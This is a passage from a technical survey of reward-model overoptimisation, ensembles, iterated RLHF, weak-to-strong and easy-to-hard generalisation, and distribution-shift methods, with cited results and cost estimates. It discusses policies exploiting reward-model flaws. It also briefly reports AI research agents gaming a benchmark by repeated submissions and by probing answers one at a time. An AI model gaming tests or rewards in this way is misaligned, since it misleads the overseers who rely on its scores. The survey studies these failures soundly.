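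In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured how much relying on the penalty alone reduces performance. They made a quarter of the simulated labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. A penalty strength of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation on its own, but the final policy was clearly worse than one trained with a weaker penalty and several reward models.

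The training algorithms may be responsible for some of the lost gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. A better algorithm could get more reward at the same divergence, but it would also be more efficient at finding any responses that the reward model overrates.

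A developer still has to decide when to stop. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it does not give a usable number for a real system. The developer can find the peak directly by saving the policy at ten points during training and having people compare each version with the starting model. With 300 comparisons per version, each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the check costs $45,000 at $15 per comparison. A flat peak would be hard to locate, but a serious decline would be obvious.

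### Collecting new labels in rounds

If the reward model fails because the policy's responses have changed, the developer can pay raters to compare the new responses and then retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds adds b × d × log k to the final score.

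With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round that covers a distance of 7.4 ends back at zero. Splitting the same distance into four rounds of 1.85 gains 1.28 points per round, or 5.1 in total. This total is optimistic because it assumes the fourth round helps as much as the first.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold score collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was smaller. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every variant they tried.

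The best variant trained each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. Using only the newest labels, or a mixed sample of the same size, worked less well. Old comparisons therefore kept some of their value after the policy had changed. But the combined dataset was up to four times as large, which probably explains much of its advantage.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original policy in every round. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, even with an updated reward model. Its responses had also become less varied, so training had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Averaging the parameters of the old and new policies gave steadier progress, but the worst runs still did not recover.

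These experiments used an extremely weak KL penalty and long training, which makes overoptimisation more likely. A developer who stops at a moderate divergence might need fewer rounds. Real raters also add delays and make mistakes that a gold model does not. Updating the reward model after every small batch can reduce the number of labels needed, but raters must be available continuously.

### Using several reward models

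An ensemble is a group of reward models that score each response together. An ensemble helps if its models make different mistakes, because when one model scores a bad response too highly, the others may not.

Suppose five reward models give a flattering answer scores of 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and all five give an honest answer 0.7. The flattering answer has the higher average, 0.8, because of one model's mistake. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0.4 for the flattering answer and 0.7 for the honest one. A third method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. If the penalty is half the variance of the scores, the flattering answer gets 0.62 and the honest one still gets 0.7.

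Coste and colleagues tested these methods with five small reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. In best-of-n with noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious methods did not, even with 12,500 responses to choose from.

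In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong.

#### Mistakes that the models share

Using human labels, Eisenstein and colleagues found a more serious limit. They pretrained the same language model five times with different random choices, then trained five reward models from each version, making 25 for each task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar test examples of chat and summaries. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. They agreed even less as a policy trained against one of them. Similar accuracy on a fixed test set was therefore not evidence that the reward models would prefer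 the same responses.

Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models were more reliable than ensembles built on one pretrained model because their members were more diverse. They are also much more expensive, since pretraining is usually the most expensive stage. Even in these ensembles, all five members rewarded some of the same faults. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for general summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

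Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if reward models' errors average out to zero, a large enough ensemble leads to the same policy as the true reward. They also prove that adding more models does not remove an error the models share. Reward models trained on the same labels will share any bias the raters had.

Disagreement between reward models is also a weak guide to the quality of ordinary responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold score. For ordinary responses it was only −0.05, so a penalty for disagreement would mostly add noise when choosing between them. Disagreement can still help detect extreme failures, since the correlation was −0.70 for responses designed to cause disagreement.

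#### Averaging the models into one

An ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every response. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging their parameters into a single model. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work in which weight averaging beat an ensemble, but they found no clear advantage when they combined reward models from successive rounds. With their smallest reward models, neither method did much better than using the latest reward model alone. With models about twice as large, ensembles improved substantially and came close to a single model trained on all the labels.

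### Searching for failures in advance

Bukharin and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, look for a reward model's mistakes before the policy can exploit them. Their method has four steps:

1. They train an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.
2. They keep the responses that the target rates above average and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
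3. They pair each of these with an ordinary response, mark the ordinary one as chosen, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons.
4. They train a new reward model and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer work.

The attacks succeeded against leading public reward models. Human judges agreed that the response the reward model scored higher was the worse one in all the cases they checked for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter model. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation.

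Adding the attacks to the training data made reinforcement learning more stable. Policies improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. Their peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit is that deciding when to stop training requires less precision.

The method needs no new human labels, but it triples the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours in these experiments. If a GPU-hour costs $2, the extra computing costs about $900, while 1,000 human comparisons would cost $15,000. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks, however, made the final policy worse, probably because they were too similar to one another. The search also depends on the second reward model giving a low score, so it cannot find a bad response that both models score highly.

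## Do labels on easy cases, or from weaker judges, carry over to harder ones?

On questions with known answers, training on labels for easy cases often works almost as well as training on labels for hard ones. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels also usually becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Both effects are less certain for human preferences. Much of the improvement seems to come from what the strong model learned in pretraining, so it may not extend to judgements the model did not learn there.

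Developers would save a lot of money if they could rely on labels from easy cases, or from weaker judges, to carry over to harder cases. At the prices estimated earlier, a comparison costs $15 from a general rater and $170 from a specialist. For some tasks, such as judging a million lines of complicated code, nobody may be able to label reliably at any price. Raters who cannot check an answer may also reward one that only looks right.

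### Learning from a weaker judge

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a model far more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute at OpenAI, with a small model in place of the human judge:

1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels.
2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, and they trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
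3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best the student could be expected to reach.

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student beats its supervisor. The performance gap recovered measures by how much:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 75%.

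A student with unlimited data could learn to reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly, including the mistakes. When data is limited, fitting the labels with a concept from pretraining, such as whether a program works, may be easier than learning the supervisor's particular mistakes. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Another version of the training added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

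The results were much worse on the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the student began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. First training the student on the text of the prompts and responses, without the preferences, raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training when accuracy peaked would have brought recovery to 30–40%, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

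Burns and colleagues do not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a model learns a lot from ordinary text about whether a review is positive or a scientific claim is true, but less about what a particular company's raters prefer.

Theory also suggests that the supervisor's quality matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and warns against training for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that copies its supervisor perfectly has no guaranteed gain.

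### Training on easy cases

In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are reliable but cover only easier cases. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores on hard questions after no extra training, after training on easy questions and after training on hard questions. For example, if these scores were 50%, 58% and 60%, training on easy questions would have given 80% of the benefit of training on hard ones.

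They defined hardness in seven ways. Six were human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly smaller models predicted the answer. In school science, for example, questions for grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and those for grade 8 as hard.

Easy training recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit across the human measures, sometimes with only ten examples in the prompt. It recovered less as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science and maths questions, grade 8 examples recovered 74% and grade 3 examples recovered 57%.

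For the same money, easy labels can even give better results on hard tasks than hard labels do. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels cost twice as much, spending the budget on easy ones gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also did better when 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. The price difference is much larger for preference comparisons, so the saving could be too, but these experiments tested only questions with correct answers.

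#### Hard for people or hard for models?

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer when they measured difficulty by the answers of thousands of language models. They used a formula with the same form as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(correct answer) = σ(model's ability − question's difficulty)

One study sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Most of the gains were at neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before training.

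These difficulty scores correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps correlated with them at 0.49 in one maths dataset and −0.08 in another. A test that uses human measures may therefore include many "hard" questions that are easy for models. However, Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as human-rated difficulty rose, so the two kinds of difficulty overlap somewhat.

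Differences between the starting models may also explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, while the main results of Hase and colleagues came from a model without that training. A few easy examples can greatly help such a model by showing it that it should answer correctly, but they help an instruction-trained model less.

The human measures matter more for a developer's budget because they determine which labels are cheap. The model-based measure is the stricter test of whether a model can go beyond what it could already do.

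#### Checking instead of solving

Reward models may carry over to harder problems better than policies do, because checking a solution is often easier than writing one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained policies and reward models on levels 1 to 3, then tested them on 500 problems from all five levels.

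A 34-billion-parameter policy trained to imitate only easy solutions solved 32.2% of the problems, compared with 35.4% for one trained on solutions from every level. Taking the most common of 256 answers raised the easy-trained policies' score to at most 46.0%. Using a reward model trained on easy problems to choose among 1,024 solutions raised it to 52.5%, though part of this gain may come from sampling 1,024 solutions rather than 256. The score also improved markedly on the hard problems.

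A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 34.0% after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on easy problems, compared with 31.4% after imitating solutions to problems of every difficulty level. One likely reason is that the reward model scored individual steps, and many steps in a hard solution resemble steps in an easy one. Few preference judgements can be split into steps this cleanly.

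Whether training carries over to new problems may depend more on their form than on their difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on short planning problems usually helped with longer ones written in the same form. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, transfer was close to zero or negative, unless the researchers trained the model in two stages designed to connect the forms.

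### When the preference dataset changes

A student can recover most of the gap on the dataset it was trained on but gain little on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a weak supervisor on half of one dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a student on those labels. They then tested the student on new comparisons from the same dataset and on the two other datasets in its category. The supervisors had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion.

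One student trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, recovered 73% of the gap on new UltraFeedback comparisons. On Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, it beat its supervisor by only 0.6 points.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference. ANCHOR is the researchers' own method.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
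| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model trained on original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Even the model in the last row scored only 61.0% on Anthropic's dataset, while the same strong model scored 72.6% when trained on that dataset. Better labels for the HelpSteer3 comparisons would not have closed that gap.

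Across the study, ordinary students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets, so some of what they learned transferred. But on average they scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on the target dataset's own labels. About 5.2 points of that gap remained when the students learned from original labels instead of their supervisors' labels, so weak supervision accounted for only about 1.2 points.

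Some of this shortfall may reflect real differences in what the judges wanted. Prompts also differ in length, averaging 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. The experiment does not separate these effects.

The performance gap recovered can also be misleading when the gap is tiny. On Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, the Qwen supervisor and ceiling model were about 0.26 points apart, so a gain of 2.75 points counted as recovering more than 1,000% of the gap.

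#### Keeping the student close to its pretrained form

Le and colleagues suggest that training on weak labels pulls a model's internal representations towards features of one dataset and away from more general ones. Their method, Representation Anchoring or ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the strong model during training and minimises

preference loss + λ × distance from the frozen copy

The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' final-layer representations of the responses. It constrains how the model represents a text, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF constrains the probability that the model writes it. ANCHOR adds about 14% to training time, and developers can discard the copy after training.

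ANCHOR was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by an average of about 0.9 points on other datasets and 1.1 on the original one. The gains in the table are much larger, but they come from the setting the researchers also used to choose λ. In one case, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic's dataset.

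The evidence for the proposed explanation is mixed. A simple classifier predicted preferences 0.9 to 4.9 points better from the ANCHOR students' representations than from ordinary students'. But stronger anchoring, which kept the representations even closer to the original, generally lowered accuracy. Le and colleagues do not claim that drift is the only cause.

A supervisor may also have to label unfamiliar data, like a rater judging work in a new field. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that students rarely recovered as much of the performance gap when the supervisor labelled data that differed from what it had learned from.

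### Extrapolation or recall?

When a student model outperforms its supervisor, it may have extended the supervisor's judgement to new cases, or the labels may only have indicated which concepts from its pretraining to use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation, because its method uses no outside labels.

Their program starts with a few random labels and searches for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others. It also removes contradictions, such as one label saying A is better than B and another saying B is better than A. Models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct labels at checking maths solutions and recognising common misconceptions. On comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, they beat models trained on crowdworkers' labels.

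The researchers also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. Another reward model gave these scores, so they may not match what users prefer.

With this method, the model did no better than guessing when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in its pretraining could reveal that preference. A company's new policy on medical advice could present the same difficulty. The model would then need labels or a written statement of the policy.

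A model can sometimes do as well with no labels as with correct ones, so success after training on labels for easy cases or from weaker judges is poor evidence that the model extrapolated from those labels. Hase and colleagues also think their easy examples drew out knowledge the model already had, and they do not conclude that the examples taught it new skills. Drawing out existing knowledge is still useful to a developer, who mainly needs the model's judgements to be right.

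A 2026 experiment at Anthropic fits this account. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding.

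Several of the agents' methods used the strong model's own predictions to correct the weak labels. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The model's preferences on those comparisons were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would help.

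### Why tests with known answers can flatter a method

Researchers can measure whether labels carry over only on cases with known answers, and people could usually have labeled those cases themselves. Pretraining text may then contain similar questions, or even the test itself. Burns and colleagues warn that knowledge beyond human ability may be harder to draw out of a model, because no human text displays it. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people will say, so they could copy human mistakes more easily than today's models copy a small model's mistakes.

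A known answer also lets researchers tune a method to the test. Anthropic's agents could submit predictions without limit, and some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught gaming the test.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests with problems that standard ones often lack. They tried methods that use only easy labels or none at all:

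- *A distracting feature.* They added a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of the answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When asked whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
- *Unbalanced examples.* They trained methods to recognise malicious computer commands using examples that were at least 99% safe. With one exception, no method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time.
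- *Questions without a factual answer.* They mixed maths solutions with political opinions. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

The exception in the second test was a classifier trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. It ranked the commands correctly 87% of the time when it used a 70-billion-parameter model's representations, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model's. Training on an easy task can therefore carry over to a very different one, but the result can depend heavily on the pretrained model.

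Full weak-to-strong training might cope better, but Canavan and colleagues did not test it. They warn that in real use, with no correct labels for comparison, such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm. Where specialists can still judge the hard cases, a developer can check for these failures with a test set of 300 specialist comparisons, which would cost about $51,000.

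## Do general methods for distribution shift help?

Training methods designed for distribution shift have mostly given small or unreliable gains over careful ordinary training. Pretraining on broad data has helped more, mainly on inputs that the pretrained model already handled well. One method that applies these ideas to preference data made reward models more accurate, but they still lost about a fifth of their accuracy on edited text. A developer can instead have the system flag unfamiliar inputs for a person to judge, which helps only if the system can detect those inputs and the person can judge them.

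### Training for new environments

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on data from several environments, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test it on another, such as sketches. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, pools the data and minimises the average loss. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the main alternatives.

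*Invariant risk minimisation* presents a method for finding features whose link to the label is the same in every training environment. The method learns a representation for which one linear classifier is best in all of them. Suppose longer responses win 90% of comparisons in one preference dataset and 60% in another, while more accurate responses win 80% in both. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to length alone would have a weight of 2.2 in the first dataset and 0.4 in the second, but one fitted to accuracy alone would have a weight of 1.4 in both. Invariant training should therefore drop length and keep accuracy. If longer responses won 90% of the time in both datasets, however, the method would have no basis for dropping length.

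*Distributionally robust optimisation* gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. Suppose 90% of comparisons are in English and 10% in Hindi. One reward model is wrong on 10% of the English pairs and 40% of the Hindi ones, and another is wrong on 13% and 20%. Ordinary training favours the first, whose average error is 13.0% rather than 13.7%. Training for the worst group favours the second. If half of all users wrote in Hindi, the second model would be wrong on 16.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for the first.

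The second model's error can't exceed 20% on any mixture of the two languages, as long as its error within each language stays the same. That guarantee doesn't cover Swahili. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that domain generalisation reduces to this kind of problem if every new environment is a mixture of the training ones.

*Varying the training inputs* means changing things that should not affect the label. Developers crop, flip or recolour images, and they paraphrase text. Mixup goes further by blending two examples from different environments, along with their labels. Developers have to know which changes are harmless. Flipping a photograph of a dog is less likely to change the correct label than rewording a legal answer.

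### Why ordinary training was hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives under equal conditions. They trained 45,900 networks and found no alternative that was clearly better than ordinary training. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier published result. They used a larger network than most earlier work, which may have improved accuracy more than some of the special methods had.

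WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of hospital, gave similar results. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) cites both projects as evidence that many special methods do not consistently beat ordinary training when researchers choose the settings fairly. It adds that ensembles often do.

One possible reason, argued in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), is that a penalty added to the loss to improve performance elsewhere can make the model fit its training data less well, which then hurts it everywhere. There is also a theoretical reason. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) prove that when new environments reweight the training groups, ordinary training, or a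 version with added noise, already has the best possible worst-case guarantee. A method can beat that guarantee only by making a further assumption about how environments differ, and the assumption may be wrong.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combines sources such as video, sound and text. Across 95 tasks, domain generalization methods still gave only marginal gains over ordinary training, and none was consistently the best.

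The gain was more than marginal in one of their tests, diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, where the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. But a model trained on the new conditions scored 99.9%, so most of the gap remained. The method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on the motor test, slightly below ordinary training. A developer facing an unknown shift would therefore struggle to choose the right method in advance.

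### How much comes from pretraining?

Better pretrained models have raised scores far more than the special methods did. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) took features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, and trained only a linear classifier on them. With ordinary pooled training, two CLIP models averaged 95.0% and 96.7% on PACS, about ten points above the DomainBed result. The paper's special method added little or nothing with the largest models.

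A model's pretraining data may contain plenty of sketches and paintings, so these scores do not show that it can handle something truly new. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested this by splitting five of the DomainBed datasets according to how closely a CLIP model's representation of each image matched its representation of the correct label before any further training. A close match meant that the model had already learned that kind of image well.

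| Training | Well-learned images | Poorly learned images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL, which matches features across environments | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that included the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary further training made the model worse. CLIPood avoids this by keeping the model's parameters and outputs close to the pretrained ones, much as ANCHOR does with a student's representations. It beat ordinary training on both well-learned images, by about 14 points, and poorly learned ones, by about 10.

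Some of the poorly learned images are harder, since even training on the test environment left a gap of 15 points between the columns. CLIPood's gap was 28 points. In photographs from wildlife cameras, it recognised 20% of the poorly learned animals, compared with 83% after training on the test environment. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods rely mainly on what models learned in pretraining and learn few new features that carry over to new environments.

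Broad pretraining also does not guarantee robustness once a developer trains the model further. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a broadly pretrained medical imaging model did worse on every dataset than a method that kept its features frozen. Preference training could help a reward model use the right features, or it could damage features the model will need later. Because these results come from images, they do not show how often either happens with text.

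### Teaching a reward model what matters

Researchers have applied both invariance and varied inputs to preference learning. One approach adds a penalty that makes a reward model less sensitive to a known cue, such as length, but the developer has to name the cue in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, 2025) introduces Crome, a method intended to avoid that requirement. Crome starts from a list of properties that should make a response better, such as accuracy and relevance, and treats everything else as potentially irrelevant.

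The method builds its training data in four steps:

1. A language model reads a prompt and its responses and lists the properties that matter.
2. It rewrites a response to improve or worsen one of those properties, changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a comparison with a known winner.
3. A program attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated prompt and labels each pair a tie.
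4. The researchers keep the artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train on them together with the original comparisons.

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. The language model might replace a correct explanation with the claim that the sky reflects the sea, and the correct version is marked as better. If the correct version is also longer, a reward model could learn to prefer length. To prevent this, the program also presents both texts as answers to a question about removing a wine stain. Neither answers it, so they are marked as tied, which trains the reward model not to favor length by itself.

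For a tie, the loss is

−½[log σ(g) + log σ(−g)]

where g is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback comparisons and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the artificial responses. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley–Terry reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

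| Type of test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Most of the gain over RRM came from safety, and Crome did worse than it on both kinds of chat. A second version of Crome, which reads both responses together instead of scoring each separately, beat RRM by 5.3 points on average.

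#### Better, or more robust?

The researchers also tested the reward models on the edited texts of *reWordBench*. The version that reads both responses together beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of edit, but its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the original text, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

In a further experiment, where the smaller Gemma 3 wrote the artificial responses, Crome's advantage over ordinary training came more from general accuracy than from robustness to edits. On edited text, Crome scored 67.9%, RRM 64.7% and ordinary training 60.0%. Crome already led ordinary training by 4.5 points on the original text, so only 3.4 points of its 7.9-point lead on edited text came from a smaller drop in accuracy after editing. Its drop was just 0.6 points smaller than RRM's.

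Ties made with unrelated prompts gave the best results on RewardBench. But on reWordBench, the researchers did better by rewriting the losing response to match the winner's content and labelling that pair a tie. The best artificial data may therefore depend on the shift, and a developer may not know what the shift will be.

Crome also helped to choose among several responses. With GPT-4 as judge, Crome's choice from four responses beat an ordinary reward model's choice 28% of the time and lost 14% of the time. With 32 responses, it won 45% of the time and lost 22%. The margin grew because fewer comparisons were ties, and Crome won about two-thirds of the rest in both cases.

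No person has to label the new pairs, but the method relies on the language model's list of what matters. If the list omits tact, for example, a reward model could learn to ignore it. The experiments covered reworded text, maths and disguised harmful requests, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work for new languages or AI agents.

### Noticing unfamiliar cases and asking a person

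A system can abstain from judging an unfamiliar case, choose a cautious action that someone could later undo, or refer the case to a person. This avoids the need to extrapolate, provided that the system can detect unfamiliar cases.

*DADAgger* (2023) describes a system that learns by imitating an expert and queries the expert only about situations where several versions of the system disagree. Training many networks would take a lot of computation, so the method gets these versions by running each input through one network several times, switching off different random parts each time.

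Suppose 10% of preference comparisons are unfamiliar to a reward model. The model is wrong on 10% of familiar comparisons and 40% of unfamiliar ones, or 13% overall. A panel of three raters is wrong on 7% of both kinds, as in the earlier estimate, and costs $15 per comparison. The table shows the total error for three ways of choosing which comparisons to refer to a panel. The imperfect detector finds 50% of the unfamiliar comparisons when 10% of all comparisons are referred, 70% when 20% are referred, and 90% when 50% are referred.

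| Share referred | Cost per 100,000 cases | Random choice | Imperfect detector | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 10% | $150,000 | 12.4% | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| 20% | $300,000 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 50% | $750,000 | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| 100% | $1.5 million | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The first $150,000 spent removes 3.3 points of error with a perfect detector, but only 1.8 points with an imperfect one. Even with the perfect detector, the remaining $1.35 million removes only 2.7 more points. Improving the detector can therefore reduce error as much as paying for many more human judgements.

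In practice, detectors miss some of the worst cases. LeVine and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence when responses were slightly damaged, so a rule based on confidence would let many mistakes through. Checking for disagreement between reward models also misses the mistakes they share. Training for robustness can make detection harder. Dong and colleagues found that some robustness methods made models less trustworthy on tests that included detecting the models' own errors and unfamiliar inputs.

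Referral also assumes that people can judge the case. If raters cannot check a long legal argument, flagging it for them will not make their judgments reliable. An AI agent also has to ask before it acts, which takes time and may lead users to approve requests without reading them.

### Keeping several readings of the labels

Stuart Armstrong, of the company Aligned AI, has proposed a more informative way to ask people for input. In *Concept extrapolation key posts*, he defines concept extrapolation as safely extending a concept or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one. When several interpretations fit the labels equally well, the system should keep them all and ask a person once those interpretations diverge.

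In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Armstrong explains his standard example, which uses labelled pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every face that isn't smiling has "sad". The labels could refer to the expression or to the word, and no number of similar pictures would settle which. A person can settle it by labelling one picture in which the two conflict, such as a smiling face with "sad" written on it.

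The same could happen with preference data. In RewardBench's maths pairs, for example, "prefer correct answers" and "prefer boxed answers" fit the labels equally well. If these two rules disagree on 1% of new pairs, a hundred labels on randomly chosen pairs would include only about one that distinguishes them. A system that knew both rules could select pairs on which they disagree, so that all hundred labels would help.

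Finding the right interpretations of the label is difficult because even a picture of a zero has many features, such as the curve at its upper left, and any of them could explain the label. Armstrong proposes looking at unlabelled examples from the new situation. If the curves of a digit always appear together in those examples, the system need not treat them as separate concepts.

#### How well it works

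Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They train two classifiers to label every training example correctly. The method then finds the unlabelled new examples on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those. It does not train them to disagree on the other new examples, because two different concepts can still agree on most cases.

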